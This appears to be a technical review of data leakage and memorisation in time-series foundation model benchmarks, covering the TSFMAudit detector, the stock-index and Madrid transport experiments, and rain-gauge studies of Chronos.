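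The new version does allow a better comparison of one model across datasets. It has zero-shot results for Moirai on 20 datasets, and results for seven ordinary networks trained on each dataset's own history. Moirai beat all seven on only three datasets: PEMS08 and Traffic, both from Californian road sensors, and AQShunyi, which records air quality in a Beijing district. Moirai's training corpus, LOTSA, contains PEMS08, Traffic and a large set of Chinese air-quality readings. The lead was largest on PEMS08, where Moirai's error was 0.241 and the best trained network's was 0.292.

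This pattern is more suggestive than the 47% to 184% range, because a generally better model should have won on some unfamiliar datasets as well. But either memorised test values or familiarity with the field could explain it. Overlap also did not guarantee a win, since Moirai lost to several of the trained networks on NN5, a set of cash machine withdrawals that is also in LOTSA.

*Position* (2026), a paper by other researchers about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, reanalysed TSFM-Bench results for 14 models and 18 datasets, including Electricity, Traffic and Solar.

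### Why low error does not reveal overlap

Where the records are missing, an auditor may have only the model itself. Looking for datasets on which its error is suspiciously low is an unreliable test, because some series are easy to forecast. Solar output, for example, is zero every night, and any competent model can forecast that without having trained on the series. A model can also have a higher error on a dataset it trained on than on one it did not. In FoundTS, TTM had an average error of 0.775 on Solar, which was in its training data, and 0.349 on an ETT dataset that was not.

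Comparing a model's error with another model's partly corrects for how hard a dataset is to forecast, but a lower error due to a better architecture can be mistaken for leakage. Searching for exact copies, as auditors of language models can do with text, is also unreliable because a rescaled or resampled series may share no values with the original.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, therefore looked at how a model learns. They reasoned that a model already trained on a dataset should need only small changes to its weights to improve on that dataset. Their method requires the model's weights but not its pretraining corpus, so it could not be used on a closed model such as TimeGPT.

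### How TSFMAudit works

The auditor takes up to 50 series from the suspect dataset and cuts them into windows of 128 steps of history and 24 steps to forecast. The model then trains on these windows for ten passes. After each pass, the software records how far the error has fallen and how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Dividing one by the other gives what Li, Xie and colleagues call adaptation efficiency:

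$$a_t=\frac{(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the error before this training, $\ell_t$ the error after $t$ passes, and $w_t$ the distance the weights have moved. (The full formula adds tiny constants to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a drop of 20%, while the weights move by 2 units, the efficiency is 0.20 / 2 = 0.10. If the weights move by 5 units for the same improvement, the efficiency is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. The method treats higher efficiency as a sign that the model has already been trained on the data.

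A model can also improve quickly because the dataset is easy, so the auditor repeats the procedure with four reference models that were not pretrained on time series. Two are small networks that start from random weights, one combines classical statistical methods, and the fourth, VisionTS, was pretrained on photographs. If all four also improve quickly, the dataset is probably just easy.

The software calculates the differences and ratios between the suspect model's measurements and those of the reference models. A logistic regression, fitted to datasets whose status is supposedly known, turns these into a score between 0 and 1. To avoid false accusations, Li, Xie and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score of any unused dataset in the calibration data. They repeated the test with 30 random splits of the datasets into calibration and test data, keeping closely related datasets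 together.

This reasoning is weaker when a model has learned a dataset thoroughly, because its error is already low and a brief round of training might hardly reduce it. The method works best if the model has partly forgotten the data and can relearn it quickly. Whether the model retains or partly forgets a dataset probably depends on how often and how recently the data appeared in pretraining.

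### How accurate it was

The test covered 137 datasets and six models: Chronos, TiRex, TimesFM 2.0, the first two versions of Moirai, and Kairos, whose training corpus draws on those of Chronos and Moirai. Li, Xie and colleagues labelled each of the 822 model-dataset pairs as used if the developers' own documents said the model had trained on the dataset, and as unused if they found no such statement.

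The table compares the full method with simpler ones, averaged over the six models. The first score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of datasets used for training that the method flagged and the share of unused datasets that it cleared, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy |
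|---|---|---|
| Error before the extra training | 0.044 | 0.528 |
| Fall in error after ten passes | 0.055 | 0.522 |
| All measurements, no reference models | 0.032 | 0.539 |
| TSFMAudit with all four reference models | 0.125 | 0.603 |

As expected, the error before training was close to useless. The full method did better but was still much closer to guessing than to a reliable test. Adding one of the reference models raised the correlation for TiRex from about −0.02 to 0.27, but no single reference model consistently improved the results for TimesFM 2.0, and for Kairos the reference models made the results worse on average.

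When Li, Xie and colleagues pooled the decisions for all six models, the correlation rose to 0.498. This looks much better, but it mostly reflects how unevenly the labels are spread:

| Model | Datasets labelled used | Datasets labelled unused |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1 | 132 | 5 |
| Moirai 2 | 117 | 20 |
| Kairos | 117 | 20 |
| Chronos | 19 | 118 |
| TiRex | 19 | 118 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 12 | 125 |

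A rule that labelled every dataset as used in training for the first three models and unused for the other three, without looking at the data, would have a correlation of 0.77 over all 822 pairs. A detector can therefore get a good pooled score by identifying the model rather than whether the dataset was in the model's training data, so the average of the separate scores for each model is the fairer measure.

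The 137 datasets are also less varied than they may appear, because half of them (68) are parts of three collections, two of climate data and one of Californian traffic. All 68 are labeled as used to train Kairos and both versions of Moirai, and as unused for the other models.

More seriously, many labels seem to be wrong. Of the 19 datasets labelled as used to train Chronos, eight belong to Benchmark II, the group that its developers kept out of training. These eight include M5 and the quarterly and yearly M4 series. They were probably mislabelled because Amazon published its training and test datasets in one online collection. Conversely, a set of Australian temperature and rain data is labelled as unused, although Chronos was trained on it as part of Benchmark I.

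TiRex has the same labels as Chronos, although its developers also list GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection as a source. Some of the 118 datasets labeled "unused" for TiRex were therefore probably in its training corpus. The Alabama solar data is labeled "used", but according to Meyer and colleagues, TiRex's developers excluded it. Because the labels are so unreliable, the low scores may understate how well the method works, and the improvement for TiRex is hard to interpret.

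A further test checked whether the method could still detect something like Elecdemand, using rescaled copies of datasets. The correlation averaged over models was 0.128, about the same as before. But the test could hardly have failed, because the software already standardises every window using the mean and spread of its own history, so a plain rescaling leaves the model's input unchanged. It also did not test resampling, which changes the shape of a series.

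Finally, Li, Xie and colleagues applied the method to TIME, a benchmark that Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built from 50 fresh datasets in *It's TIME*. They assumed that none of the six models had trained on this data, so they counted any detection as a false alarm. The method raised eight false alarms across the 300 model-dataset pairs, four for Moirai 1 and the others for Chronos and TiRex. This rate of 2.7% is low, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero. Li, Xie and colleagues also cite the result as support for TIME's claim to be free of leakage, which is circular because their test assumed that claim was true.

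If the false-alarm rate was also 2.7% on the labelled datasets, a balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that the method detected only about 23% of the datasets used for training. An alarm would then be a good reason to look more closely at a model's training data, but no alarm would be weak evidence that a benchmark score is free of leakage. Better labels would give a more reliable estimate. Yang and colleagues avoided the labelling problem in their rain-gauge research by adding copies of series to a model's training data themselves.

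## Related series from the same dates: the stock-index and Madrid transport experiments

Dataset records and audits such as TSFMAudit are used to check whether the test series itself was in the training data, so they miss indirect leakage through related series. Two experiments have tried to measure how much such leakage helps, one with stock indices during the 2020 crash and the other with public transport in Madrid.

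### How a shared shock reaches a forecast

Suppose a corpus contains Germany's DAX share index through 2020 but not the American S&P 500. Both indices were near record highs in mid-February 2020, then lost a third or more of their value in about five weeks as the pandemic spread.

In some training windows, the history ends in February and the part to predict contains the crash. Training on these windows makes the model assign a higher probability to a steep fall after a similar history. In the test, the model receives the S&P 500 up to the same February day. This history looks like the one in training because the two markets had moved together for months and rescaling removes the difference in level. The model may then forecast a fall that nothing in the S&P 500's own history justified.

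This can happen even if the model never receives a date. But a calm rise also comes before many uneventful months, so the model has to rely on finer details of the history or on the first days of the fall, which are unlike almost anything else in the corpus. A model that receives calendar information could link the fall to the date directly.

The related series also has to move in much the same way as the target. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* that the corpora of Moirai, Time-MoE, Toto and Sundial, another pretrained model, contain Melbourne's weather up to May 2021 as well as the city's pedestrian counts, whose test period is late April 2020. They present this only as a possible leak, and it is probably a small one. Melbourne was in lockdown that April, which a model can't learn from weather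 records. A model that trains on one series at a time also can't learn how rain affects the number of people walking.

### The S&P 500 experiment

Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch, because an existing foundation model might already have contained the leak. Of the 484 series in the training data, seven were stock indices: the DAX, the Dow Jones, and the main indices of Brazil, France, Britain, Japan and Canada. The other 477 recorded cash machine withdrawals and monthly tourism. The S&P 500 was the test series and appeared in neither version of the training data.

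The two versions differed only in the dates of the stock data. The first used January 2015 to June 2019 for training and the rest of 2019 for choosing the model's settings. The second moved both periods one year later, to January 2016 to June 2020 and the rest of 2020. Each covered five years, and their total sizes differed by five observations out of about 206,000. About 1,600 observations in the second version, less than 1% of the total, overlapped with the test dates.

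Each version was trained ten times with different random seeds. Before 1 May 2020, the mean absolute error with the overlap averaged 190 index points, about 12% lower than the 217 without it. From 1 May on, the averages were almost equal, at 108.7 with the overlap and 108.3 without it. For scale, the S&P 500 fell from about 3,390 points to 2,240 during the crash.

The results for each seed, ordered by the gain before 1 May, show how much the runs varied:

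| Seed | Reduction in error before 1 May, points | Reduction from 1 May on, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 92 | 40 |
| 3658 | 62 | 33 |
| 1425 | 42 | 38 |
| 4013 | 32 | 16 |
| 2287 | 25 | 2 |
| 9675 | 23 | −50 |
| 1680 | 6 | 0 |
| 410 | 3 | −41 |
| 4507 | −7 | 9 |
| 8936 | −10 | −50 |
| Average | 27 | 0 |

The ten early gains have a standard deviation of 32 points, so the average gain has a standard error of about 10 (32/√10) and a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 50 points. The benefit is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to nearly a quarter of the error. Treating the twenty runs as independent, instead of pairing them by seed, gives a similar interval of 7 to 46 points.

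For the later period, the interval runs from about −26 to 25, so there could still be a sizeable gain or loss despite the equal averages. Meyer and colleagues argue that the advantage was specific to the crash. A more direct test of this is to subtract each seed's later gain from its early gain. The average difference is 27 points, with an interval of about 8 to 46, which supports their claim.

These intervals reflect only the variation between training seeds. The models from all ten seeds forecast the same index through the same crash, so the intervals don't indicate how much overlap would help with another shock or another market.

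### What else could explain the gain

Meyer and colleagues ran a separate automatic search for the best settings for every seed and version, so each comparison is between two different networks. For seed 3658, the network without the overlap had two layers and made 6 passes through the data, while the one with it had five layers and made 19. These differences may account for some of the 62-point gain. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the effect of random differences, but there may also be a systematic one, because the search evaluated one version on the calm second half of 2019 and the other on the more volatile second half of 2020, which is inside the test period.

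The version without the overlap had also never been trained on a crash of this scale, because its stock data began in 2015. The version with the overlap may have learned that stocks fell in these particular weeks, or just that steep falls tend to continue and then partly reverse. A model could learn that general pattern from the 2008 crash without training on the test period. A third version, trained on 2008 but not on 2020, would help to separate the two explanations.

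The choice of indices also made leakage easier, because the thirty large American companies in the Dow Jones are also in the S&P 500. This makes the Dow closer to a near-duplicate of the S&P 500 than to a loosely related series.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that large foundation models are likely to be more susceptible than this small network, because they can memorise more and their corpora probably contain more series related to any given test. That may be right, but each event also makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus. The seven indices were the only financial series in the experiment, so the network had little other relevant training data when it was tested on an eighth. It also made between 5 and 20 passes over its data. Yang and colleagues note that the experiment did not use a released foundation model. When they later planted near-duplicates in training data, the effect depended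 on the model family.

### The Madrid transport experiment

The Madrid result is larger. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, Joaquín Amat Rodrigo and Javier Escobar Ortiz used metro, bus, road and train ridership from 2024. They held out the metro series for testing and trained two models on the other series, one only up to the start of the metro test period and the other through the end of it. Training through the test period was associated with a 43% lower mean absolute error (248 versus 439).

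Meyer and colleagues attribute the whole gap to indirect leakage. This is correct in the sense that nobody forecasting metro ridership on the split date could have had the later bus and train figures. But the second model also had more and newer training data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of quantity and recency from the effect of shared events.

Suppose the test period included a public holiday and a week of heavy rain. The second model could have forecast better because it learned from the bus and train data what happened on those days, which is the effect in question. It could also have forecast better because it had more examples of Madrid's weekly cycle, in which case the same number of extra weeks from 2023 would have helped just as much. Or travel habits may have changed during 2024, and newer data would then help with any later forecast too.

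Replacing the overlapping weeks with an equal amount of older data would show how much the quantity of data mattered. Using the same weeks from another city would show how much of the effect came from events particular to Madrid. Without these comparisons, 43% is best read as an upper limit for the effect of shared events in this one case. The stock experiment controls better for the amount of data because both versions had the same number of years, although one still had newer data.

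Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the Madrid data was also close to ideal for leakage. Nearly every training series was highly correlated with the target, whereas a public corpus mixes a few series closely related to any test series with thousands of unrelated ones.

### When later training data made forecasts worse

A much larger comparison suggests the opposite. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five models that other researchers had trained on the daily share returns of individual companies, with the Chronos and TimesFM designs. Each model has a separate version for every year, trained only on data up to December of that year.

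This lets researchers repeat the same forecast with different training cut-offs. For a forecast starting in 2010, the clean version is the one trained through 2009. Chen and colleagues compared it with the versions trained through 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving each the same history as input. They did this for monthly stock market returns since 2001, over horizons of one, three, six and twelve months.

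In the closest parallel to the S&P 500 experiment, models were trained only on American companies and tested on 13 other national markets. The test markets were absent from training, but the later versions had seen American returns from the same dates. Even so, for the median market, the later versions had a higher squared error than the clean version in all 20 combinations of model and horizon.

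The squared error rose mainly with the update that first reached the forecast period. Moving from the version that was a year out of date to the clean one lowered the error by 0.85% of a simple historical-average forecast's error. Moving one more year, into the year being forecast, raised it by 5.7%.

A little algebra shows how extra information can do harm. If a forecast misses the actual value by $e$ and the new model changes the forecast by $D$, the improvement in squared error is

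$$e^2-(e-D)^2=2eD-D^2$$

If the actual return is 2 percentage points above the forecast, raising the forecast by 1 point reduces the squared error from 4 to 1. Raising the forecast by 5 points increases the squared error from 4 to 9, even though the change is in the right direction. The later versions often changed the forecasts a lot, but the changes did not match the original errors closely enough to reduce the squared error.

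This result shows that overlapping dates are not enough to conclude that a score is too high, but it does not refute the stock-index experiment. Chen and colleagues averaged over about twenty years, and the 2020 crash lasted only a few months of that, so a gain during crashes could coexist with losses at other times. Their models learned from daily company returns and then forecast monthly market returns, which may have made specific events harder to recognise. Each yearly version also came from its own training run, so the comparison measures the effect of swapping one model for another, not of adding one year's data.

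### Do hourly and daily versions count as one series?

A daily version of an hourly test series is a likely source of indirect leakage, although the fev-bench rules do not count it as overlap. According to Meyer and colleagues, the TiRex and TimesFM papers do not count it either. Two other pretrained models, Moirai-MoE and FlowState, however, are designed on the assumption that patterns carry over between frequencies, which their networks exploit.

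Meyer and colleagues count versions of one series at different frequencies as leakage for two reasons. The versions remain highly correlated when their dates are aligned. A foundation model is also supposed to capture the overall course of a series, so it should recognise the same trends and seasonal patterns at any resolution.

A model may not be able to use the information, even though the first reason shows that it is there. The 2020 crash took 23 trading days, which is 23 steps in a daily series, about five in a weekly one and one or two in a monthly one. A model that learned the daily shape might not recognise the monthly one. The Seattle traffic results support this, since training on five-minute readings gave Moirai no advantage on daily forecasts.

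The second reason is stronger against developers who deliberately pool data of different frequencies. They expect learning to transfer between frequencies, so it would be odd to assume that leaked information never does. Still, a model may transfer a general pattern, such as a weekly cycle, without transferring what it memorized about one bad week.

The cautious rule is easy to follow when building a benchmark, since it only requires leaving out resampled copies of training data. But a reader has less reason to assume that such copies raised an existing score much.

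### One cut-off date for every model

Meyer and colleagues want all test data to come after the last training observation of any model in the comparison, because no list of datasets can rule out every related series. If three models have corpora ending in December 2023, June 2025 and March 2026, the test for all three starts in April 2026. Meyer and colleagues also demand new test data, because a date rule alone would still allow tests on series whose earlier history was in the corpus.

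They reject a permanent cut-off such as the end of 2023, because it would stop developers from training on recent patterns. With a moving date, though, a model trained through September 2026 rules out the data from April to September when it joins the comparison, and the older models need testing again. Five-minute traffic readings accumulate quickly enough for this, but eight quarters of economic data take two years, by which time most of the models will have successors. The rule also depends on developers disclosing when their training data ends, unless the forecasts are made before the outcomes exist, as on live platforms.

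Newer data may also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. This matters little when ranking models on the same new data, but a great deal when comparing old and new scores to see how much leakage helped. Yang and colleagues found that one version of Chronos had a loss about 8% lower on American rain-gauge records from June 2024 onwards than on records from 2010 to 2014 from the same pool. Its training corpus included no readings from these gauges, but it did include readings from neighbouring gauges for the same dates as the older records. The pattern of rainfall had changed enough between the two periods that they could be told apart with a simple statistic and no model, so the higher loss on the older records does not show that the overlap made forecasts worse.

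## Rain gauges: measuring the advantage of having seen the data

Meyer and colleagues did not establish how much leakage raises the scores of real foundation models, because the Moirai comparison swapped whole corpora and the stock-index experiment used a small, purpose-built network. Yang and colleagues used American rain gauges to set an upper limit on the advantage of having seen the data for one released model family, Chronos. The Chronos training files include records from some of these gauges but not from others nearby. In a second experiment, they added copies of rainfall records to training data and counted how many times a model had to train on a record before it forecast that record unusually well.

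### Two sets of gauges

The Chronos corpus includes daily records from the U.S. Historical Climatology Network, a set of weather stations selected for their long, good-quality records. Many stations outside this network report to the same national archive, but the corpus does not list them. Yang and colleagues cut 576-day windows from the 2010–2014 records of both groups of stations. Each window has 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast, like the windows Chronos trained on.

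A corpus may list a dataset without including every window from it, so Yang and colleagues compared each window with the released training data day by day, after converting hundredths of an inch to tenths of a millimetre. Of 300 windows, 299 matched on every day. They dropped the other because the training file lacked one of its days. The comparison group has 300 windows from gauges outside the corpus. The evidence that these windows are absent is weaker, because it comes from the list of datasets, not a search for their values.

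The typical outside gauge is 39 km from the nearest corpus gauge, so the two groups recorded many of the same storms. Yang and colleagues compared each outside window with records from the five nearest corpus gauges, and the median correlation with the most similar record was 0.63. Chronos also trained on a global reconstruction of the weather on those dates. The outside gauges are therefore subject to indirect leakage, and the comparison measures only what training on a gauge's own record adds to training on its neighbours' records. Any general familiarity with American rainfall should improve forecasts for both groups about equally and so cancel out.

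### Why MASE barely responded

About 73% of the days in these records are dry. Chronos draws many possible futures and uses their median as its point forecast, so if most of the futures are dry on a given day, the forecast for that day is zero. Suppose that over ten days, 6 mm of rain falls on one day, 4 mm on another and none on the rest. An all-zero forecast is off by an average of 1 mm a day, and every version of Chronos that forecasts zero throughout has the same error, however much it has memorised.

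The smallest version of Chronos had exactly the same MASE as each larger version on at least 97% of windows. The 46-million-parameter version had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same as an all-zero forecast would have had.

Weighted quantile loss did little better. If a model forecasts zero at every quantile, its loss at level $q$ is $2q$ times the total rainfall. The average of $2q$ over the levels 0.1 to 0.9 is 1, so dividing by the total rainfall gives a score of 1. The median score across windows was also 1.0000.

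Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, which is the quantity that Chronos's training minimises. Chronos assigns a probability to each possible range of values for the next day, and cross-entropy adds up how surprising the true values were:

$$\text{CE}=-\sum_{h=1}^{65}\log p\left(z_h \mid \text{history},\, z_1,\dots,z_{h-1}\right)$$

where $z_h$ is the range containing the true value on day $h$. The 65th term is for the symbol that marks the end of a series. The model receives the true values of all earlier days at each step. A true value with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total and one with a probability of 5% adds 3.0, in units called nats. If a model has partly memorised a storm and raises the probability of the right amount of rain from 5% to 10%, cross-entropy falls by 0.69, while the median forecast stays at zero.

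They acknowledge that they chose this measure after seeing how the other two behaved. The choice is reasonable, but it means the limits below apply to the model's probabilities. On data with so little rain, an advantage of a few per cent in cross-entropy might not change a MASE leaderboard.

### The gauges in the corpus were harder to forecast

For all four sizes of Chronos, cross-entropy was higher for the corpus gauges than for the outside gauges. It should have been lower if training on a gauge's record helped. The last two columns of the table give the largest advantage compatible with the data, as a percentage of the outside gauges' cross-entropy.

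| Chronos version | Corpus gauges | Outside gauges | Difference | Difference after adjustment | Upper limit on advantage | Upper limit, nearby gauges grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 141.4 | 136.9 | +4.5 | +2.6 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 46M | 139.7 | 134.7 | +5.0 | +3.2 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 201M | 133.3 | 128.7 | +4.7 | +2.8 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 709M | 130.7 | 126.3 | +4.4 | +2.6 | 5.0% | 5.7% |

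Having trained on a record is unlikely to make it harder to forecast. The more plausible explanation is that the corpus gauges have less predictable rainfall, perhaps because of how the network selected its stations. That could hide a real advantage, so Yang and colleagues measured each window's difficulty without using a model:

$$d=\frac{\text{average rainfall over the 64 forecast days}}{\text{average day-to-day change over the 512 days of history}}$$

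This is the MASE of an all-zero forecast, so the property that made MASE useless for scoring the models made it a convenient measure of difficulty. It was 5.2% higher for the corpus gauges. They then fitted a regression,

$$\text{CE}=\alpha+\beta\,[\text{gauge in corpus}]+\gamma\,d+\text{error}$$

in which $\beta$ is the difference between the groups at equal difficulty. The adjustment removed about 40% of the original difference, but the corpus gauges were still harder.

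To get an upper limit, they redrew the stations at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated $\beta$ each time. For the 46M version, 95% of the results lay between −6.5 and +12.9 nats. The largest leakage advantage in this range, at $\beta$ = −6.5, is 4.8% of the outside gauges' average. Spread over the 65 scored steps, it would give each true value about 10% more probability.

Resampling single stations treats each one as independent, although neighbouring gauges record the same storms. Resampling whole map cells of two degrees by two degrees is safer, and when Yang and colleagues did this, the limits rose to between 5.2% and 5.7%.

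### Models that had not trained on the gauges

The adjustment corrects only for the kind of difficulty that $d$ measures. As a second check, Yang and colleagues scored five models whose published corpora don't list the corpus gauges: two sizes of Moirai, two versions of TimesFM, and Lag-Llama. Neither group of gauges was in these models' training data, so any difference between the groups must come from the gauges themselves.

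The models use different loss functions, so Yang and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of that model's loss across windows. All five found the corpus gauges harder:

| Model | Corpus gauges in its training data | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, four sizes | Yes | 0.070 to 0.079 |
| Moirai small | No | 0.076 |
| Moirai large | No | 0.060 |
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | No | 0.113 each |
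| Lag-Llama | No | 0.141 |

The average gap was 0.026 smaller for Chronos than for the other models. That is equivalent to an advantage of 1.2% of cross-entropy, but the 95% interval runs from a 5.8% advantage to a 3.3% disadvantage. The upper limit is close to the earlier upper limits, although this method does not use the difficulty measure.

The 1.2% figure also depends on which models serve as controls. The two Moirai models have an average gap of 0.068, slightly smaller than Chronos's 0.075, so a comparison with Moirai alone would show no advantage. The apparent advantage comes from TimesFM and Lag-Llama, which may simply react more strongly to wet periods. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the variation in TimesFM's loss, but at most 21% for any other model.

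Moirai is also an imperfect control. The pretraining data listed in *GIFT-Eval* come from Moirai's original corpus and include 862 series of daily precipitation from a collection of American climate data. If those series cover 2010 to 2014, Moirai trained on some of the same storms. That should affect both groups of gauges about equally, so it probably had little effect on the comparison.

### How small an effect the study could find

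Yang and colleagues calculate that the true advantage would have to be 11.5% for the study to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The unadjusted difference for the 46M version has a standard error of about 5.5 nats, or 4.1% of the average. A result is significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of that, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 11.5% (2.8 × 4.1%).

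The upper limits are much lower than this because the observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would produce. If the two groups had been exactly equal, the same unadjusted data would have ruled out only advantages above about 8%. An advantage of 7% is therefore outside the limits, but a repeat of the study with other gauges could easily fail to detect an advantage of that size.

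A better measure of difficulty would have made the study more precise. Yang and colleagues also tried three other definitions, which gave upper limits between 0.8% and 3.3%. One of them, the share of dry days in the forecast period, alone accounted for 94% of the variation in cross-entropy. Removing that much variation should reduce the margin of error to about ±2% and the smallest advantage the study could reliably detect to about 3%.

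Under this definition, the upper limit for the 46M version was 3.0%. With a margin of error of 2%, the estimate would have to be an advantage of roughly 1% for the corpus gauges. That is difficult to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' statement that the corpus gauges remained harder under every definition. An advantage of 1% would still be within the margin of error, and it would agree with the 1.2% from the control models. On this evidence, training on a gauge's record most likely lowers cross-entropy by no more than 1% or 2%, and may not lower it at all.

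### Why newer records would not do

Yang and colleagues collected 1,055 windows of rainfall, starting in June 2024, that cannot have been in Chronos's training data because they were recorded after its release. They decided against measuring the advantage by comparing the corpus gauges with these windows, because rainfall had changed between the two periods.

Yang and colleagues had set up a check for this before running any model. It describes each window with simple statistics, such as the share of dry days and the strength of fluctuations at different speeds. For each statistic, it calculates the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen window from one group has a higher value than one from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means the statistic does not separate the groups. They decided in advance to reject any comparison in which even one statistic had an AUROC above 0.60.

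The comparison between corpus and outside gauges from 2010 to 2014 passed, at 0.535. Both comparisons with the newer records narrowly failed, at 0.602 and 0.607. The problem was clearer in the models' losses. The 46M version's cross-entropy was 124.4 on the newer records and 139.7 on the corpus gauges, so a direct comparison would have suggested that training on a record makes forecasts of it 12% worse. Even if training had given the corpus gauges a true 7% advantage over the outside gauges, the loss on the corpus gauges would still have been slightly higher than on the newer records.

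*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found the same fault in published tests of whether particular data had been used to train a model. Simple rules that never used the model could reliably separate the training data from the comparison data, so a method could succeed on those tests without detecting anything about the model.

Passing the check is weak reassurance, though. It tests one statistic at a time, and with about 270 stations in each group it cannot distinguish an AUROC below 0.57 from chance. It did not detect the difference in difficulty that the regression later corrected.

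### Planting copies in the training data

To find out how much repetition it takes to produce an advantage, Yang and colleagues built a small training corpus from 5,932 other rain gauges. It had 8,000 ordinary windows and copies based on another 180, which they planted in three forms:

- exact copies of the window
- near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99 with the original and the same range of values
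- blends of the window with another one, like those that Chronos's TSMixup procedure creates

They planted each window 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, with ten windows for every combination of form and number. They then continued training each model on this corpus for ten passes. One exposure means training once on a window or on an altered copy of it, so a window planted twice had 20 exposures.

Training on rainfall improves forecasts of all rainfall, so the researchers scored 400 unplanted windows from the same gauges as controls. A planted window stood out if it improved more than 95% of the controls did. A dose counted as detectable if at least four of its ten windows stood out, or if their average improvement was significantly larger than the controls'. Four or more windows would stand out by chance about one time in a thousand.

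The results for the 46M version of Chronos show how abruptly exact copies began to matter:

| Exposures | Exact copies standing out, of 10 | Average extra improvement for exact copies, nats | Near-duplicates standing out, of 10 | Blends standing out, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 8 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 9 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
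| 320 | 10 | 156 | 2 | 3 |

The average advantage was about 2% of cross-entropy at 10 exposures and 17% at 20. These averages are rough because two of the ten windows accounted for about two-thirds of the gain at 20 exposures. Near-duplicates and blends didn't reach the threshold at any dose.

Other models behaved quite differently. The next table gives the smallest number of exposures at which each form became detectable. The figures in brackets come from a second run that scored the windows after every pass and so could test smaller numbers of exposures.

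| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos 46M | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos 709M | 20 (8) | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200M | 10 (9) | 40 (16) | 20 (24) |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500M | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai small | None | None | None |

TimesFM was the only family that responded clearly to altered copies. Yang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that its loss function may be the reason. It scores the forecast values directly, so a model that has trained on a near-copy can score well by reproducing much of the original. The single Lag-Llama result for blends is probably due to chance, since none of the ten windows stood out individually and the effect did not recur at higher doses.

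Moirai small showed no detectable advantage even after 320 exposures. Yang and colleagues had trained it at a tenth of Chronos's learning rate because higher rates, which change the parameters more at each step, made its forecasts worse. They repeated the run at Chronos's rate and rescored Moirai with TimesFM's loss function, but exact copies still had no detectable effect. They could not train Moirai large stably at any rate they tried.

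The thresholds compare training settings as well as designs, since each family had its own settings. But the learning rate doesn't explain TimesFM's result, because TimesFM also had a rate ten times smaller than Chronos's and memorised exact copies at least as quickly as Chronos did.

### What the detectors could and could not find

Yang and colleagues also tried to detect which gauges Chronos had trained on. Four scores based on the model's loss had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing. They then tested one signal from TSFMAudit, the distance a model's weights move during a short fine-tuning run. The weights moved slightly more for the corpus gauges than for the other groups, when they should have moved least. Li and colleagues had ranked this signal as the weakest in their method, so this failure is limited evidence about TSFMAudit as a whole.

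All of these methods worked on planted data that the model had trained on many times. After 320 exposures, every loss-based score separated exact copies from the controls with an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the weights moved less than half as far for planted windows as for windows the model had never trained on.

At 20 exposures, however, three of the four scores were between 0.47 and 0.59, although the copies already had a sizeable average advantage. The fourth reached 0.89 by comparing the model's loss with that of the same model before the planted training. An outside auditor doesn't have that earlier version, so for the real gauges Yang and colleagues had to use Moirai small as the reference. The detectors' null results on the real gauges therefore rule out heavy memorisation but add little to the upper limits for anything milder.

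### How often Chronos trained on each record

Yang and colleagues estimated Chronos's exposure to the gauges from its published training procedure. Ansari and colleagues trained it on 51.2 million windows, nine-tenths of them from TSMixup series. A third of those series were unblended, and each of the 28 datasets had an equal chance of selection, so the expected number of unblended windows from the climate network is

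$$51.2\text{ million}\times 0.9\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{28}\approx 549{,}000$$

These windows average about 524 days, because some series are shorter than a full window. Together they cover about 287 million days. The network's records contain about 235 million days of measurements, so training covered each day about 1.2 times on average. Each day also appeared about six times within blends.

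A planted exposure contains exactly the 576 days that the test later uses. Pretraining windows start on random days, so Chronos would usually have trained on part of a test window together with the days before or after it. The chance that it had trained on a particular test window with exactly the same start and end was about 1 in 551.

Measured by days covered, pretraining gave each record about one exposure, compared with the 8 to 20 at which exact copies became detectable in Chronos. In the second run, Yang and colleagues also scored windows after a single exposure. One of ten windows stood out for the largest Chronos and none of ten for TimesFM 1.0. Chance alone would produce about this many, but ten windows are too few to exclude a modest effect. For the largest Chronos, the true share of windows that stand out could be as high as 45%.

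Memorisation should have been easier in the planted experiment than in pretraining, because the copies made up 19% of the corpus and were the last thing the model trained on. A window from early in Chronos's pretraining would have been followed by millions of others, which could have overwritten whatever the model had retained. Yang and colleagues therefore expect the thresholds in pretraining to be higher, but they did not test this.

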